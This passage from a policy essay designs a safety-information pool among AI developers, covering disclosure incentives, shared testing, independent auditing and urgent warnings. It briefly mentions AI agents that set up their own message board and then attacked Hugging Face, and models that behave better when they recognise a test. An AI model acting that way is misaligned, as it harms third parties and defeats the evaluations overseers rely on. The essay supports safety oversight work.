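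A developer can disclose a finding, hide it, or avoid making it in the first place. If it avoids making the finding, it can sign a null return that is completely true as far as it knows, or nearly so if the return covers only whether it found anything.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this problem for firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm can reveal good news and withhold bad news, and customers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding something or never checked. If disclosure is compulsory, the firm has to reveal bad news too, so the information is worth less to it and fewer firms pay to get it. The paper shows that either system can be better for society. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may likewise deter some AI developers from testing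 rigorously.

An example shows how this interacts with hiding. Suppose a search for dangerous behaviour lowers a developer's payoff by 3 and has a 50% chance of finding a serious problem. Finding and fixing the problem before release raises the payoff by 12, while disclosing it lowers the payoff by 10. If the pool catches the developer hiding the problem, the developer loses access worth 40. The table shows the average gain or loss from each choice, compared with keeping access and not searching.

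| Choice | No duty to share | Duty, 5% detection | Duty, 30% detection | Duty, 30% detection, disclosure costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Look and share any finding | −2 | −2 | −2 | **1** |
| Look and hide any finding | **3** | **2** | −3 | −3 |

When detection is weak, the developer looks for a problem, fixes it and tells nobody. Raising the detection rate to 30% makes hiding no longer worthwhile, but the developer responds by not looking, so the problem goes unfixed even in its own model and everyone is worse off. The developer looks and shares only if disclosure also becomes less burdensome. If a pool tightens its audits without making disclosure less burdensome, its members may look for fewer problems and so have less to report.

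Developers have other reasons to look for problems. They need to know whether their products work, and customers and regulators may ask. If finding the problem were worth 20 to the developer instead of 12, the developer would look for it and share the finding with a 30% detection rate, even at a disclosure cost of 10.

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, reach a different conclusion for security breaches. In their model, firms with a duty to report spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some enforcement practices may shift spending back towards prevention. The effect seems to depend largely on what the enforcer punishes. Firms have a reason not to look for breaches if it punishes only those that knew about a breach and kept quiet, but they have to look to protect themselves if it punishes any unreported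 breach.

The stricter approach is to suspend a developer for any serious incident that someone else discovers first. This would punish honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's first search of its transcripts, which missed a set of runs with internet access. It would also give developers a reason to keep outsiders away from their models.

### Earning access by testing

Under a shared testing rule, all six members run the same tests on their models each quarter and share every result. A member whose models pass everything has contributed as much as one whose models fail, because members earn access by testing, whether or not they find problems. A member that doesn't run the tests loses access.

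With the figures in the last table, a developer that runs the search and shares the result gets 38, which is the 40 that access is worth minus an average loss of 2. If it refuses, it loses access and gets at most 3 from searching privately. Not searching, which previously carried no penalty, now means losing access to the pool.

Polinsky and Shavell point to the same solution. If a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, compulsory disclosure would no longer discourage investigation and would be the better policy.

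Clean results are also more informative than null returns. If a model behaves properly in 1,000 independent trials, the other members can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such trials. They can't make that estimate from a null return that omits the number of trials, because the developer may have run ten thousand trials or none.

The weakness is that a test detects only the problems it was designed to detect. Polinsky and Shavell give examples from American product rules. Bicycle makers had to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers had to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but didn't have to test for poisonous smoke. An AI testing programme written in early 2026 might well have had no test for agents setting up their own message board, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

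Developers can also prepare for tests they know in advance, and a model may behave better because it recognises a test. The programme would therefore need to change regularly and include some tests that members don't see beforehand. It would also need a full disclosure rule for serious findings made outside the programme. That rule would have all the problems of hiding described above, but members would have less incentive to avoid looking for such findings, since they would have to keep staff and tools for the programme anyway.

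Suppose the programme has 20 tests, each developer runs them on four models a year, and each run takes ten days of staff time to set up, carry out and interpret. That comes to 800 days a year, or about four full-time employees. At $500,000 per employee, the programme would cost a developer $2 million a year before computing costs. The largest developers could easily afford this, but a small company hoping to join might not be able to, so the pool could let newcomers start with fewer tests.

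Developers may care less about money than about what rivals could learn from test results on an unreleased model. Members could delay sharing capability results until release, as long as urgent warnings didn't have to wait. They should not agree to hold back models until the pool has reviewed them, because that would raise the same competition-law problem as a joint slowdown.

### Who checks the tests

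A developer can run every test on the list and still learn very little if it gives the model too little time, uses an easy setting or stops when the answers look good. So someone else has to repeat a sample of the tests.

The hiding calculation gives the size of that sample. If concealing a bad result saves a developer 10 and exposure would end access worth 40, an outside tester has to repeat more than a quarter of the tests to deter concealment, assuming that a repeat always exposes a false result. For 80 tests a year, that means at least 21. At the same price per test, these repeats would add about $500,000 per developer, or $15 million across the pool. A tester could repeat fewer tests by concentrating on the results that would be most embarrassing to disclose.

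Nobody could aim for 25% in this way under a full disclosure rule, because nobody has a list of all the findings a developer has made. A testing programme creates such a list, so the tester knows that 80 results are due and can choose which to repeat.

Several organisations might do the checking. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and don't cover Amazon or Microsoft.

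If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. It would be safer for the pool to appoint one tester for all six members, pay it from their fees and publish its methods. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up could take this on, since it is meant to certify auditors. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three were discussing such a body before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. But if the largest developers set up and fund the body, it too would have to show that it is independent of them.

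Some of the tests could come from SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) includes a plan to publish reusable tests based on the incidents that members report. If the pool adopted these, each serious finding would become a test that every member had to run, and the programme would gradually cover failures that its designers hadn't imagined.

### Sending urgent warnings to everyone

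The first three rules don't cover a developer that hasn't contributed but faces an immediate danger. As the last section argued, a threat to withhold a warning from that developer isn't credible, because most of the harm would fall on the public. An open warnings rule therefore gives developers urgent warnings whether or not they have contributed.

A workable version might require a member to issue a warning as soon as it can if it has evidence of a hazard likely to affect other organisations and thinks waiting for the next regular exchange would increase the harm. The member would send the warning to every developer and affected organisation that can receive it securely, whether or not they contribute, and would explain what to look for and how to reduce the danger. Only members in good standing would receive full logs, methods of reproducing the problem and later analysis, unless an outsider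 needs them to protect people.

Existing proposals support the distinction in timing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which argues for an antitrust exemption, says real-time sharing would help address many risks from advanced models. SAFE's draft would have members tell affected organisations as soon as possible, send a confidential report to the exchange within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

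Four business days is a reasonable deadline for a report, but it is much too long for a warning about agents that are attacking other companies. However, the Frontier Model Forum cautions that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that the developer has already found the cause. The first warning should therefore be brief and marked as unconfirmed, and the sender shouldn't be penalized if a warning sent in good faith turns out to be wrong.

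The exemption weakens the pool's power over members. Suppose urgent warnings account for 15 of the 40 that access is worth. A developer that loses access then loses only 25, so the chance of detection needed to deter hiding findings rises from 25% to 40%. In practice the exemption weakens deterrence by less than this, because developers would never have believed a threat to withhold urgent warnings.

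Members might also misclassify findings. If warnings counted towards a member's contribution, members would send many false alarms. If urgent findings went to everyone while routine ones stayed with members, a developer might call an urgent finding routine to keep it from a rival outside the pool. A better rule would give no credit for sending a warning, treat failure to send one as a breach, and let the operator reclassify a routine report as urgent. It could at least require developers outside the pool to say whether a warning applied to them, so that the sender would learn how widespread the problem was.

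### Whether to exclude anyone

The first argument for reciprocity is that developers share little without it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers pass these reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaws. The Forum's agreement is an exception, but it has no public minimum for contributions.

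A good rule can also build the ability to detect problems. A developer that must run tests every quarter has to employ people who know how to run them, and its safety team can tell management that the company would lose access to the pool if it cut their budget. Regular contributions also keep those people in touch with their counterparts elsewhere, and some of the Cyber Threat Alliance's most useful sharing comes from such contacts. If the pool required no contributions between crises, its contact list might be out of date when the next one came.

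The case against excluding a developer is that it can harm outsiders more than the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a wider version of this problem, in which many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to reduce them.

In an average year, the six developers make three serious findings between them, and each should reach the other five developers, which makes 15 deliveries. The annual quota would exclude 61% of members, all of them honest, so about nine deliveries would fail. If one delivery in ten would have revealed a danger that the recipient had missed in its own models, the quota would leave about one such danger a year unnoticed.

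This objection is decisive against withholding urgent warnings from non-contributors, and strong against any rule that shuts out honest members by chance. It is much weaker against withholding routine test results or jailbreak collections from a developer that could contribute but refuses, although jailbreaks can harm outsiders too. An operator would have to classify a jailbreak as urgent if it worked widely and unlocked something dangerous.

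Some penalties let members keep receiving safety findings. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. A developer that hid a finding would forfeit the deposit but still receive the pool's data. With a 25% chance of detection and a disclosure cost of 10, the deposit would have to exceed 40 to replace exclusion completely. With a 5% chance of detection, it would have to exceed 200, which members may refuse to pay. A pool could also publicly name members that missed their tests, as long as an independent body had confirmed that they missed them.

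The most defensible rule gives routine access to members that take part in shared testing, requires full disclosure of serious findings from any source, and makes urgent warnings available to everybody. It should rely on deposits or public notice before resorting to exclusion. An annual quota is unnecessary because the testing programme serves the same purpose better.

### A checklist for judging a proposed rule

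1. How often would an honest, careful developer lose access because it had nothing to report?
2. Can a developer earn the same access with a trivial report as with a serious one?
3. Does the definition depend on what the system did, or on the developer's view of why?
4. For the most embarrassing finding a member might make, is the chance of detection greater than the cost of disclosure divided by the value of what the member would lose?
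5. Does a developer that stops looking lose anything?
6. Can an outsider list everything a member owes and check a sample of it? Who chooses and pays that outsider?
7. How many hours would it take an urgent warning to reach a developer that has never contributed?
8. Does each developer remain free to decide when to release its models?
9. If the pool actually imposed its penalty, would anyone outside the offending company be in more danger?
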